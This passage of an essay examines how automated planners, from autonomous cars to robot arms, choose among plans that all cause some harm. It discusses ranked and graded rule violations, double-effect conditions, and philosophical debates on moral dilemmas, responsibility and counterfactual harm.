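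In a worked example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. The rules, from most to least important, are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in lane. Each plan gets a grade for its violation of each rule, with 0 for no violation. The planner multiplies the collision grade by 32 and the progress grade by 4, adds the lane grade, and chooses the plan with the smallest total.

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined |
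|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass without returning, a little further on | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane without a collision | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The lane grade goes up to 3 and the progress grade up to 6, so violations of those two rules total at most 27 and can never outweigh a collision, which counts for 32.

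The grades also fix a weakness of strict rankings. With exact measurements, a trajectory that violates the top rule by 3.005 and the next by 100 ranks above one that violates them by 3.006 and 2, because a difference of 0.001 on the top rule outweighs any difference on the second. With grades, 0.5 and 1 km/h over the speed limit can count as the same, while 10 km/h over counts as worse. Coarse grades can reverse the order that exact measurements would give two trajectories, but Halder and colleagues found in 10,000 simple test problems that this error shrinks as the grades become finer.

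Halder and colleagues then tested the planner with 12 ranked rules in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a step-by-step method, which finds the best possible score on the top rule, holds that score fixed while it improves the next, and continues down the list. The step-by-step method found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. In the rest, the two methods did almost equally well, but the step-by-step method took 4.9 seconds on average and the new one 0.38 seconds. Each plan covers only three seconds of driving, so the step-by-step method is too slow to use on the road. Even 0.38 seconds is longer than the simulated car's 0.2-second interval between plans. The failure rate is weaker evidence about step-by-step ranking in general, because they implemented it by generating random trajectories and discarding any that missed the fixed scores.

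Because these trajectories break rules on purpose, Halder and colleagues want a safety operator or an automatic checker to approve each one. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. This is sensible when such a manoeuvre exists, but a car that can no longer avoid every collision has no such manoeuvre.

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) compares forbidding violations with penalizing them. A simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells, and the centre cell is off limits unless a sign permits entry. One version of the planner discards every push it predicts will break the rule. Another adds a penalty of 6.7 centimetres, half the width of a cell, to the cube's remaining distance from the goal for each violation. A third ignores the rule. Each version made 400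 runs.

| Planner | Reached the goal | Kept the rule about the centre cell |
|---|---|---|
| Discards violations | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Puts a price on violations | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Ignores the law | 99.8% | 11.3% |

The penalty made the planner obey the law considerably more, with a small loss of success. But it was low enough that a shortcut through the centre was often still worth taking, which a strict ranking of the law above the task would not allow.

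Waldner and colleagues also gave the robot a fallback duty: if the cube is in the forbidden cell, move it to the nearest legal one. This duty applies only after a violation, whereas all of the aircraft's concerns apply all the time. In one experiment the researchers changed the law in the middle of each run. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 112 of those the change had just withdrawn permission for it to be there. No later action could undo the violation, but the fallback duty limited how long it lasted. In 114 of the 152 runs the cube was back in a legal cell by the next step.

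### How a harm common to all plans distorts a rule

A fallback has to compare bad plans, so it matters how it treats a harm they all share. Suppose a house will burn down whatever a rescue robot does (−10). The robot can save a dog (+5), either carefully or in a rush that breaks a neighbour's wrist (−2).

| Plan | Total | Total without the house | Worst single harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −10 |
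| Careful rescue | −5 | +5 | −10 |
| Hasty rescue | −7 | +3 | −10 |

A planner that chooses the highest total picks the careful rescue, with or without the house. The −10 appears in every total, so it cancels when the planner compares them.

The house burns down under every plan, so its loss cancels when a rule compares the plans with each other, but not when a rule compares each total with zero. The fifth condition of Lindner and colleagues' double-effect rule requires the total value of the outcome to be positive. With the loss of the house included, all three plans have negative totals, so the rule forbids the robot from saving the dog. Without that loss, both rescues would meet the condition.

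In the tram example, the rule's verdict depends on how many unaffected people the modeller lists. Lindner and colleagues count +1 for each person alive and −1 for each person dead. Pulling the lever saves five and kills one, for a total of +4, and doing nothing gives −4. If the tram has already killed ten people further up the line, the totals fall to −6 and −14. Pulling the lever is still better by 8, but the rule now forbids it because the total must be positive and nobody can undo the ten deaths. If the modeller instead adds ten people who are safe at home, the totals become +14 and +6, and even leaving the five to die meets the positive-total condition.

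The traditional principle has less trouble with this. One formulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* concerns the good and bad effects of an act, and ten earlier deaths are not an effect of pulling the lever. It also requires an agent to attain the good effect without the bad one if possible. Lindner and colleagues' five conditions include no such comparison with other plans.

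One simple repair is to leave unavoidable harms, and goods that every plan shares, out of the total. Another is to subtract the total for doing nothing from the plan's total, so that the condition is met when the plan improves on inaction. Both give +5 for the careful rescue. A drawback of subtraction, as of the do-no-harm rule, is that the verdict depends on what counts as doing nothing.

A rule that compares plans only by their worst harm fails in a different way. All three plans in the table have a worst harm of −10, so the rule ranks them equally, and the injury to the neighbour's wrist makes no difference. A method that Tůmová and colleagues describe as close to their own has a similar fault. It finds the longest unbroken run of rules, starting from the top of the list, that a robot can be sure of keeping. If nothing the robot does will keep the top rule, no such run exists, and the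 lower rules have no effect on the choice of plan.

The aircraft's comparison avoids this by moving down the ranks after a tie. But when every plan violates a concern, the program can still miss avoidable harm, because it ignores how badly each plan violates that concern. If every landing site had people on it, a landing that hit one person and a landing that hit twenty would each violate "do not collide with people" once. Halder and colleagues' planner has the same problem in their traffic experiments, where the collision rule has only two grades, kept and broken. Once a collision is unavoidable, scraping a parked car and running into a pedestrian get the same grade, so the planner chooses between them using rules about lanes and speed limits. Halder and colleagues note that other gradings are possible, and this problem is a strong reason to use one. Separate concerns for different victims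 and degrees of injury would also help.

### Who decides the order?

A ranking's quality depends on how it orders harms, and reasonable people disagree about the order. Grandi and colleagues imagine a childcare robot that has one toy for two children. Its goals are that each child has a toy, that nobody takes a toy from anyone else, and that both children have the same number of toys. No plan achieves all three. If giving each child a toy ranks highest, the best plan is to give the toy to one of them, but if equality ranks highest, the robot keeps the toy.

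The aircraft study also ranks harms inconsistently. Its general policy treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, but when the brakes fail, damage to the runway lights counts as worse than damage to the aircraft. This may be justified because other pilots need the lights, but Dennis and colleagues don't give a reason. The general policy also treats even slight harm to a person as worse than any harm to animals.

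Formal verification cannot settle such questions. Dennis and Fisher make this point about a robot that used Asimov's laws as its ranking. Their checks established that the program followed the ranking, but not that the ranking matched the values of the people concerned. The 2013 paper accidentally illustrates the problem, because its code listing for the brake failure numbers the concerns in the opposite order from the text. If the program used those numbers with the published comparison, the unmanned aircraft would drive straight at the manned one, and this would still be the most ethical plan under its ranking.

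A defender of rankings can answer that every way of choosing between harmful plans ranks harms. Even a policy of always doing nothing does so, since it allows any harm that results from inaction, however serious. People can at least examine and dispute a written ranking before an emergency. Designers can also test it on cases with a clear answer, as Dennis and Fisher did with the empty field. Such a test would immediately expose a reversed list.

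Many disagreements also make no difference to the choice. When the brakes fail, the aircraft turns left under any order that puts danger to people, on foot or in another aircraft, above damage to equipment, so nobody needs to decide whether the runway lights matter more than the aircraft. Where a disagreement does matter and neither side can defend its order, the designer can leave the two concerns unranked. One of Grandi and colleagues' methods of comparison treats giving the toy to one child and giving it to the other as incomparable, so the robot may do either. That is acceptable for a toy, but for graver harms, a planner with several incomparable plans needs some way other than the ranking to pick one.

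### Searching too little

A fallback clause lets a planner break a rule when it has no better plan, which will often happen if it considers few options. In the aircraft study, a plan is available if the route planner has supplied it. If the route planner had overlooked the empty road, the aircraft would have landed among the power lines, and this would still have counted as the most ethical plan available.

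Halder and colleagues' planner works from a limited number of random trajectories, so it is not guaranteed to find the smallest violation. Frenetix, one of the planners they compared it with, examined about the same number of trajectories and found a better one in 25.8% of the 1,750 scenarios. In at least a quarter of the scenarios, then, their planner accepted a worse violation than it had to. Waldner and colleagues' planner likewise returns the best of the plans it has generated, which may not be the best plan possible.

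A fallback can also start when there is no violation to repair. For the planner that discards violations, the robot arm's duty to leave the forbidden cell came into force 129 times, but in 68 of them the cube wasn't in the cell. The planner had misjudged the cube's position from the camera image. Such mistakes also caused many of the real violations. With exact positions, the same planner kept the law in 93% of runs instead of 64.7%. A four-centimetre safety margin around the cube alone raised the figure from 64.7% to 88.7%.

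Considering another option can only improve the planner's choice or leave it unchanged, because the ranking always puts a plan without violations first. But if people accept "no better plan was available" as an excuse, the planner's designers benefit when it considers fewer options. Separating the choice of plan from the decision about whether to excuse the harm can reduce that benefit. In an emergency, the planner should carry out the best plan it has found when time runs out. An investigator can later use Lindner and colleagues' test for avoidability to judge whether the harm was really unavoidable, with more time to search for alternatives than the planner had.

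Designers can also require the planner to consider certain options, such as braking as hard as possible, before using the fallback. The approval step that Halder and colleagues propose is a weaker protection. A checker who sees only the proposed trajectory can confirm that it breaks a rule, but must search separately to find out whether another trajectory would have followed the rule.

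## Is a planner blameless when no harmless plan is left?

Suppose the driver in version B of the car without brakes swerves left and breaks the cyclist's leg because every other plan kills somebody. This plan follows a least-violation rule, but that does not settle whether the driver wronged the cyclist. Some philosophers think a person in a dilemma does wrong whatever they choose, while others think a person who takes the best remaining option has done nothing wrong. They also disagree about whether people can deserve blame for something they could not have prevented, and about how to judge someone whose own mistake led to the dilemma.

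### How two duties produce a contradiction

Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory leaves no room for genuine dilemmas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have seriously challenged this only in the last sixty years or so. One well-known argument against dilemmas derives a contradiction from them. For Sophie, who can save either of her children but not both, it goes like this:

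1. Sophie ought to save the first child, and she ought to save the second.
2. If a person ought to do each of two things, they ought to do both. So Sophie ought to save both children.
3. If a person ought to do something, they can do it. So Sophie can save both children.
4. But Sophie cannot save both children.

Philosophers call the step from two duties to a combined duty "agglomeration", written (OA and OB) → O(A and B), where O means "ought". They call the step from duty to ability "ought implies can", written OA → CA, where C means "can".

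Anyone who believes in dilemmas has to reject one of these principles. E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg rejected "ought implies can", so on their view Sophie fails in a duty she could not have met. Bernard Williams (1965) and Bas van Fraassen (1973) rejected agglomeration. On their view, Sophie has a duty to save each child and could fulfil either duty, but she has no duty to save both. Opponents of dilemmas, such as Michael Zimmerman, can keep both principles by holding that Sophie has only one duty, all things considered, which is to save one child or the other. People already reason this way about a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning strangers. Hardly anyone thinks the swimmer does wrong by failing to save the other.

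The same principles explain why the passenger's bruise is a simpler case than Sophie's choice. No plan prevents the bruise, so "ought implies can" alone removes any duty to prevent it. Agglomeration matters only for harms that the planner could avoid one at a time. The Asimovian rule has agglomeration built in, because it requires a plan to avoid every avoidable harm at once. No plan in version B does this, so anyone who accepts "ought implies can" must reject the rule as an account of the driver's duty, even if it is useful for detecting dilemmas.

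A second argument uses neither principle. It assumes that no act is both required and forbidden, and that anyone who ought to do something also ought to do whatever it necessarily involves. Saving the first child necessarily involves not saving the second, so Sophie ought not to save the second child. But she also ought to save that child, which contradicts the first assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes these assumptions as harder to give up than the other two principles. Lemmon, who believed in dilemmas, thought that a logic of duty without the first assumption would contain only truisms and paradoxes. Defenders of dilemmas commonly reject the second.

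People who believe in genuine moral dilemmas need a reason to reject "ought implies can" other than the dilemmas themselves, or the dispute ends in a standoff. Some critics do reject the principle on independent grounds. Peter Graham's *'Ought' and Ability* (2011), whose abstract appears on PhilPeople, argues that it is false, though the paper suggests that something like a restricted version may be true. Examples alone cannot show that genuine dilemmas exist, because one of two duties may be stronger even if nobody can tell which.

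Version B is not a genuine dilemma in the usual philosophical sense, because the duty to spare three lives overrides the duty to spare a leg. Both camps can therefore agree that the driver should swerve left. Sophie's case is much harder for the opponents, because the same duty applies to both children and cannot override itself. Some philosophers also find the duty to do "one or the other" less convincing when every option is forbidden than when several are required. A choice between two charities is easy to describe that way, but Sophie saves one child by handing over the other.

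### Regret, guilt and what the planner still owes

Williams thought that conflicting duties resemble conflicting desires more than conflicting beliefs. When people discover that one of two beliefs is false, they drop it without regret. But an unsatisfied desire can survive as regret, and so can a duty that a person had to leave undone. Ruth Barcan Marcus (1980) likewise argued that the duty remains in force, so guilt about it is appropriate. She concluded from this that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts arise less often, which for the driver means having the brakes inspected.

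Marcus also answered the complaint that rules which produce dilemmas must be inconsistent. A set of rules is consistent, in Marcus's sense, if in some possible world people could obey all of them in all circumstances. A defence lawyer must keep a client's confidences and must also be candid with the court. These duties conflict when the client commits perjury, but not in a world where clients never do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, knowing this does not help a lawyer whose client has just lied in court.

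Defenders of moral dilemmas take the feelings that Williams and Marcus describe to be evidence of wrongdoing. Whichever child Sophie saves, she will feel guilty, and people would think less of her if she didn't. If guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, and it is appropriate after either choice, then Sophie does wrong either way.

One objection is that this argument assumes its conclusion. An army medic who must amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain but need not think the amputation was wrong. Regret can feel as strong as guilt, but guilt includes the belief that one has done wrong. Describing Sophie's feeling as appropriate guilt therefore already assumes that she did wrong.

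Another objection is that guilt can be understandable in someone who is not at fault. In Terrance McConnell's example, Bill is driving carefully when a seven-year-old boy on a sled skids under his car and dies. Bill could not have seen him coming. If Bill calmly announced that he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the parents no apology, he would be right that he was not at fault, but most people would find his reaction chilling. Strong feelings about having caused a death are therefore poor evidence of wrongdoing.

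A blameless person may still owe something to the victim. Ross held that someone who breaks a trivial promise to help a person in need should make it up to the person they let down. By the same reasoning, the driver who swerves left should stop, call an ambulance and explain what happened, even if swerving was right. Lisa Tessman goes further, arguing that some moral requirements protect people from losses that nobody should ever have to bear, so no benefit elsewhere can make up for breaking them. If two of these requirements conflict, the person fails morally whatever they do. Tessman's view fits Sophie's case better than the cyclist's, because a leg injury usually heals.

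### Duties for someone who will break a duty

People who are going to break a duty often have further duties about how they break it. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard logics of duty handle them badly. In Chisholm's example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours, but he doesn't go. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them so.

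All of this could easily be true together, but the standard logic derives a contradiction from this ordinary case of unhelpfulness. It implies that the man ought to tell the neighbours he is coming, because he ought to go and going requires telling them. It also implies that he ought not to tell them, because he isn't going.

A common remedy is to treat the second duty as conditional and derive it from a ranking of outcomes. The best outcome is that he tells them he is coming and goes, the next best is that he stays at home and says nothing, and the worst is that he promises to come and leaves them waiting. His unconditional duty is to bring about the best outcome overall. His duty given that he stays at home is to bring about the best outcome in which he stays at home, so he should say nothing. The two duties can no longer contradict each other, because each is defined over a different set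 of outcomes.

James Forrester's "gentle murder" example, from 1984, challenges a different part of the logic. Suppose Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does kill him, he ought to do it gently. Smith does kill Jones. He therefore ought to kill him gently, and since killing gently necessarily involves killing, he ought to kill him. The last step assumes that whoever ought to do something ought to do whatever it necessarily involves. Many defenders of dilemmas want to reject this assumption, and Forrester's example gives them a reason that has nothing to do with dilemmas. The example isn't decisive, though, because one can keep the assumption and read Smith's duty as conditional or as concerning only the manner of the killing.

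A least-violation rule works like a conditional duty. The driver's first duty is to hurt nobody. If every available plan hurts somebody besides the passenger, the driver should choose the best of them, which is the left swerve. This doesn't imply an unconditional duty to injure cyclists. If a sandbank appears, the driver no longer has a duty to swerve left, because the condition no longer holds.

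Chisholm's man and Forrester's Smith could both have obeyed their first duty, but the driver in version B cannot. All three should choose the best option left. Doing so doesn't excuse the man or Smith for breaking the first duty, and Smith is still a murderer even if he kills gently. The driver needs no excuse if it was never possible to spare everyone.

Conversely, an option that would otherwise be wrong can become permissible because another option exists. Graham (2023) examines such cases in *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?* Suppose that, to save others, a bystander may divert a tram onto a track where it will kill one man, but could instead stop it by shoving the same man against it, which would only break his leg. Shoving him might be wrong if it were the only way to save the others. But once the bystander may kill him by diverting the tram, the man has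 every reason to prefer a broken leg.

### Could the person have prevented it?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) begins with everyday excuses such as "I had no choice" and "It was unavoidable", which seem to rely on the principle that a person is responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt attacked this principle in 1969 with examples in which somebody is ready to interfere but never has to.

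In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen (2025) describes a man named Henry who has promised to feed a cat but is invited to spend a week with the President at Camp David. He goes, and the cat starves. Unknown to Henry, a neurosurgeon called Nellie is ready to alter his brain if he decides to stay, so that he would change his mind and go. Henry never wavers, so Nellie does nothing. Many people would call Henry responsible for leaving, even though he could not have stayed.

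In 1978, van Inwagen proposed principles about results meant to survive such examples. Under one, people are responsible only for facts they were once able to prevent, and another applies the same condition to particular events. Suppose a gunman kills a man whom a hidden second gunman would otherwise have killed before evening. For van Inwagen, a death from a different cause is a different event. The first gunman could have prevented this particular death, and so may be responsible for it, but he could not have prevented the fact that the man was dead by evening.

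Another of van Inwagen's examples is close to version B. A rider on a runaway horse can steer it but cannot stop it. He takes a road he knows leads to Rome because he hopes to injure some Romans. He doesn't know that all the other roads lead there too. The rider has a wicked motive and takes part in causing the injuries, but according to van Inwagen he is not responsible for the fact that the horse runs through Rome, since it would have done so whichever road he took.

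John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza reply that people can be responsible for inevitable results. In their example, Sam shoots a mayor for reasons of his own. A friend had secretly put a device in Sam's brain that would have made him shoot if he had hesitated, so the mayor's death was inevitable, yet Sam seems fully responsible for it. Van Inwagen can answer that Sam is responsible for the particular killing but not for the general fact that the mayor died. Many readers will see this as a technicality, because people who blame Sam for the death don't usually distinguish the two.

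In the 2025 paper, van Inwagen therefore argues from fault instead. If a bad result is somebody's fault, there is something that person should have done and didn't do. "Do it" would then have been the right advice if they had asked what to do. But that advice is right only if they were able to follow it. For example, it would be bad advice to tell a friend with a couple of hundred dollars in the bank to take a date to a restaurant in Paris tonight, because the friend can't afford it. So a result can be somebody's fault only if they were able, at some point, to act otherwise.

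In Nellie's case, van Inwagen accepts that "stay and feed the cat" was not the right advice for Henry, because Henry couldn't follow it. This argument implies that the cat's death was not Henry's fault if he was never able to act otherwise at any earlier time either. Yet Henry's own conduct is the same with or without Nellie, so anyone who thinks that fault depends on how a person actually decided will reject the advice test. One could also blame Henry for not deciding to stay, which is a smaller fault than causing the death. He could have made that decision, although Nellie would then have had to reverse it.

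Van Inwagen's 2025 conclusion is also weaker than the 1978 principles, because for blame it requires only that the person could have acted otherwise, not that doing so would have prevented the harm. Every driver in version B could have acted otherwise, so the 2025 conclusion excuses none of them. The 1978 principles are more specific, and allow blame for the pedestrian's death if the driver stays on course, because a swerve would have prevented it. But if the driver had no earlier chance to prevent the emergency, they rule out blame for the fact that somebody besides the passenger got hurt.

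Even so, the older principle cannot show that the driver who swerves left is blameless, because that driver could have prevented the broken leg by killing the pedestrian. The driver may still be blameless, since being able to prevent a harm is only one condition for being responsible for it. The reason must come from outside the principle, and the obvious candidate is that every way of preventing the broken leg was worse.

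### When the trouble began with an earlier mistake

Van Inwagen's words "at some point" allow for an earlier fault. In his example, a dispatcher sends an ambulance driver to 778 Dowling Street. The driver repeats the address correctly but speeds to 78 Downing Street, and the patient dies. The driver had taken so much methamphetamine that, according to the doctor who examined him, he couldn't have remembered an unfamiliar address for more than two minutes. Once he had forgotten it, he couldn't drive to the right place. He is still responsible, because he took the drug voluntarily and knew what it did to him.

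An earlier choice is relevant to blame only if the person neglected a duty in making it. Being able to have chosen differently is not enough, since a driver could have avoided almost any crash by staying home that morning. Van Inwagen's argument begins from something the person *should* have done. A driver with no reason to doubt the brakes had no duty to stay home, but a driver who skipped a brake inspection did neglect a duty.

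Some philosophers think that real moral dilemmas arise only when someone has already neglected a duty. Alan Donagan held that moral rules are absolute but contain unstated conditions that prevent them from conflicting. People can still create a dilemma for themselves by doing wrong, for example by knowingly making two promises that they cannot both keep. Donagan did not see this as a flaw in moral theory, because the theory already forbids the second promise and someone who makes it anyway has little ground to complain about the consequences.

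Sophie's case is a problem for Donagan's position because the guard is at fault for her choice and she did nothing to bring it about. To deny that she faces a dilemma, Donagan has to find a condition in the rules that leaves her with a permissible option.

Other opponents of moral dilemmas deny that even the person with two promises faces one. Thomas Hill argues that morality requires people, who are imperfect and often guilty, to act rightly from each moment on. A theory that gave wrongdoers no further guidance would be of little practical use, because there are so many of them. Hill's answer seems more useful for the driver who skipped the inspection. The driver must still choose between the loss of a leg and the loss of a life, and the earlier negligence is no reason to choose the greater harm.

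To decide what to do, the planner therefore considers the plans that remain now, even after a mistake of its own. To decide whether the broken leg was somebody's fault, one must also consider the plans that were available earlier. A driver who swerves left makes the right choice, but is still to blame if negligence made that choice necessary.

### Whether a later mistake counts as fixed

A planner may also foresee its own future failures. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) discusses the Professor Procrastinate case, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk.

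| What the professor does | What happens to the student |
|---|---|
| Agrees and reviews the paper | gets a first-rate job offer |
| Declines, so the student asks someone else | gets a second-rate job offer |
| Agrees but never reviews the paper | gets no job offer |

The professor is able to review the paper, but if she agreed to, she would put it off and freely choose never to do it. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because the outcome would be better than if she agreed. Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her.

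Jackson and Pargetter take the actualist side. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they distinguish evaluating options from choosing which options to compare, a choice that depends on the question one is asking. If the question is whether the professor should agree, one compares agreeing with declining, and declining is better. If the question is whether she should agree *and* review the paper, that combination is better than the alternatives. She therefore ought to decline, and she ought to agree and review the paper, although she cannot do both.

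This is a problem for Jackson and Pargetter, who insist that no ethical theory should make it impossible for someone to do everything they ought to do. They can reply that if the professor did agree and review the paper, agreeing would not lead to failure, so she would have no duty to decline. But then she has that duty only because she is unreliable. Critics object that actualism lets people off too easily, since the worse their habits are, the less they are obliged to do.

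Possibilism has the opposite problem, because following it may cause the worst outcome. If the professor agrees, as possibilism requires, the student gets nothing. Philosophers have made the case more serious by supposing that the student's life is at stake. A friend who knows the professor well would surely advise her to decline.

Possibilists answer with a conditional duty of the kind needed for Chisholm's example. The professor's unconditional duty is to agree and review the paper, but given that she won't review it, she ought to decline. As for the friend, Fred Feldman points out that the best advice may be false. If hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, and the child always does the opposite of what they are told, one should tell the child to turn left.

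This reply brings the two sides closer. Both can tell an unreliable professor to decline, and they mainly disagree about whether she fails in a duty when she does. The possibilist's answer seems better, since the only obstacle to the first-rate offer was her own free choice. *Probabilism* proposes a third view, on which the future is open and there may be no settled fact about what she would do.

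The definitions of avoidable and unavoidable harm used for planning are possibilist, because they count every plan that the planner can carry out, whether or not the planner would finish it. The student's loss of the first-rate offer is therefore avoidable. If the definitions excluded plans that the professor would abandon halfway, all the remaining plans would lead to the loss, and her laziness would be enough to make it count as unavoidable. Thieme (2025), in *Actualism and Joint Harm*, finds a similar problem in theories of harm itself. The leading theories hold people's other free choices fixed when assessing whether an act harms somebody, and Thieme defends a possibilist account instead.

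### Harm that one could permissibly avoid

A broken leg that someone could have prevented only by killing another person is avoidable in a rather empty sense. Graham (2020), in *Avoidable harm*, proposes a stricter sense, in which a harm must be *permissibly* avoidable, meaning that there was a way to avoid it without acting wrongly. The person concerned must also accept the harm knowingly and conscientiously, and their motive must not be to avoid doing wrong. Graham argues that avoidable harm in this sense matters in at least three parts of morality: rescuing people, harming people in defence, and making sacrifices beyond what duty requires.

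Suppose a lifeguard can reach only one of two struggling swimmers, and one of them could get ashore alone, but only by letting go of a small child. If letting go would be wrong, that swimmer's drowning is not permissibly avoidable, and the lifeguard has no reason to give it less weight. If the swimmer is instead staying in the water to win a bet, the lifeguard could reasonably go to the other one first. If the swimmer stays only because they mistakenly believe leaving would be wrong, the second condition fails, so the drowning still doesn't count as avoidable in Graham's sense.

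Graham takes the possibilist side on later choices. He counts a harm as avoidable over time if the person *would be able* to take each later step, even if they would not take it. *Actualism, Evaluation and Prerogatives* (2019) describes a case that Graham uses against actualism. An agent can save two of three people without sacrificing anything. The agent knows, however, that they would then choose to save the third person as well and lose a leg. If we hold that later choice fixed, saving the two amounts to saving all three and losing a leg. Morality doesn't normally require such a sacrifice, so it seems permissible for the agent to let all three die. That is absurd, because the agent could save two people and stop there. Since the agent can permissibly avoid losing the leg, that loss doesn't excuse letting the two die.

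Graham holds that permissibility depends on the facts, not on what the agent believes. So a driver in version A who cannot see the sandbank and swerves into the cyclist has caused a permissibly avoidable harm. Blame is a separate question, which depends on whether the driver should have seen the sandbank.

Graham's first condition also suggests changing the Asimovian rule so that a plan is permissible if no *permissible* plan avoids any of its harms. In version A, the revised rule still permits only the sandbank plan.

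In version B the rule is circular. It is satisfied if only the left swerve is permissible, because then no permissible plan spares the cyclist, and the left swerve avoids all the deaths. But it is also satisfied if only staying on course is permissible, or if only swerving into the two people on the right is permissible. To choose among these three answers, we must already have judged that a death is worse than a broken leg. Given that judgment, the left swerve is the permissible plan, and a driver who did nothing to cause the emergency is not to blame for the cyclist's broken leg.

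## May a planner cause a harm that would have happened anyway?

A planner can cause a harm that is unavoidable. Suppose a man is trapped on a railway line and a train will kill him at step 2. The planner can neither free him nor stop the train, but at step 1 the planner shoots and kills him.

If the model records only whether the man is dead at the end, shooting him and doing nothing have the same outcome. The do-no-harm rule, which compares a plan with versions of itself with actions left out, permits the shooting because he is dead with or without the shot. The Asimovian rule, which compares a plan with all the others, permits it because no plan leaves him alive. If the planner could free him, the Asimovian rule would require the rescue, but the do-no-harm rule would still permit the shooting because leaving out the shot does not free him.

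The problem comes from judging plans only by their final state, and it gets worse the longer the plan runs. If a model covered the next 150 years, everyone alive today would be dead at the end of every plan. Both rules would then permit a murder today, because it would add no avoidable death.

### Recording how the man died

A modeller can close the gap by recording more than whether someone dies, but the verdicts depend on which details the modeller adds.

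| Harms in the model | Do-no-harm rule on shooting | Asimovian rule on shooting | Asimovian rule on doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| the man is dead | permits | permits | permits |
| the man is dead; the planner shot him | forbids | forbids | permits |
| a bullet killed him; a train killed him | forbids | forbids | forbids |

In the last row, deaths from different causes count as different harms, much as van Inwagen treats them as different events. Each death is then avoidable, because shooting the man would prevent his death by train. The planner therefore faces a dilemma, although almost anyone would say it should not shoot.

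The middle row gives the verdict most people would want. Krarup and colleagues' simplified rule gives it too, because it marks any harm that one of the planner's actions produces. But the modeller has assumed this verdict. The extra entry counts "the planner shot him" as a harm on top of the death, without explaining why it is one or how serious it is. Both the reason and the seriousness are needed to decide whether the planner may shoot him if the shot would also save five other people.

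### Killing the doomed to save others

The ban on harm as a means can rule out a plan that the other two rules allow, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of an action that brings an inevitable harm forward. In it, a harm h, a goal g and a further fact p all start false. The planner's only action makes p and h true. An outside event then makes h true regardless, and also makes g true if p and h were both true or both false just before the event.

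The Asimovian rule permits the action because no plan avoids h, and the do-no-harm rule also permits it. But without h among the action's effects, p is true and h is false when the event occurs, so the plan doesn't reach the goal. The harm is therefore a means to the goal, and the ban on using harm as a means forbids the plan.

The planner in this example has no reason to act, because doing nothing also achieves the goal by leaving p and h both false. In a modified footbridge case, the planner has something to gain by acting. Suppose the tram will reach the five people at step 1, and the bridge will collapse at step 2 and kill the large man standing on it. The model records only whether he is dead, and the tram stops if he is dead when it arrives.

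The do-no-harm rule, which forbade pushing him in the original case, now permits it. The Asimovian rule used to forbid both options but now forbids only doing nothing, because that leads to five avoidable deaths. The ban on harm as a means still forbids the push, since without his death the tram would have killed the five.

This protection is easily lost. If the model represents the man's body blocking the track and his death as separate facts, deleting only the death leaves the tram blocked, so his death counts as a side effect and the ban permits the push.

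The ban also fails to protect the man on the railway line. Suppose the planner's goal is that he be dead. If we delete his death from the effects of the shot, the train kills him and the goal is still achieved. The death that the shot causes is therefore not a means to the goal, so the ban permits the shooting. The principle of double effect forbids it, because one of its conditions rules out bad goals. It would also forbid a shooting with a harmless goal if the modeller had classed shooting people as bad in itself. Both conditions concern the planner's action and goal, so the approaching train makes no difference to them.

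### Would the victim have been better off?

Philosophers have met the same gap in trying to define harm. On the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off overall if the agent had not performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe this as the most widely accepted definition and turn it into a measure.

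The account has trouble with pre-emption, in which one cause brings about an effect that another would otherwise have caused. In Ben Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm, or at most a millisecond's worth. Richens and colleagues describe a thief, Alice, who steals Bob's golf clubs moments before another thief, Eve, would have taken them. Alice has surely harmed Bob, even though he would have lost his clubs anyway.

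To measure harm, Richens and colleagues choose a default action, such as giving no treatment. They compare how well off a person is with how well off the same person would have been under the default. The harm is the difference if the person would have been better off under the default, and zero otherwise. In symbols, the harm is the expected value of max(0, U* − U), where U is the value of the actual outcome to the person and U* is its value under the default.

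One illustration of the measure uses a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

| Out of 100 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| die of the treatment | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| die of the treatment but would have survived without it | 0 | 0 | 10 |

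The treatments save the same number of patients, but doctors prefer the first because it never kills anyone. The measure matches this preference, with a harm of 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. A planner can multiply this harm by a chosen weight and subtract the result from the value of the outcome. With a weight of 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

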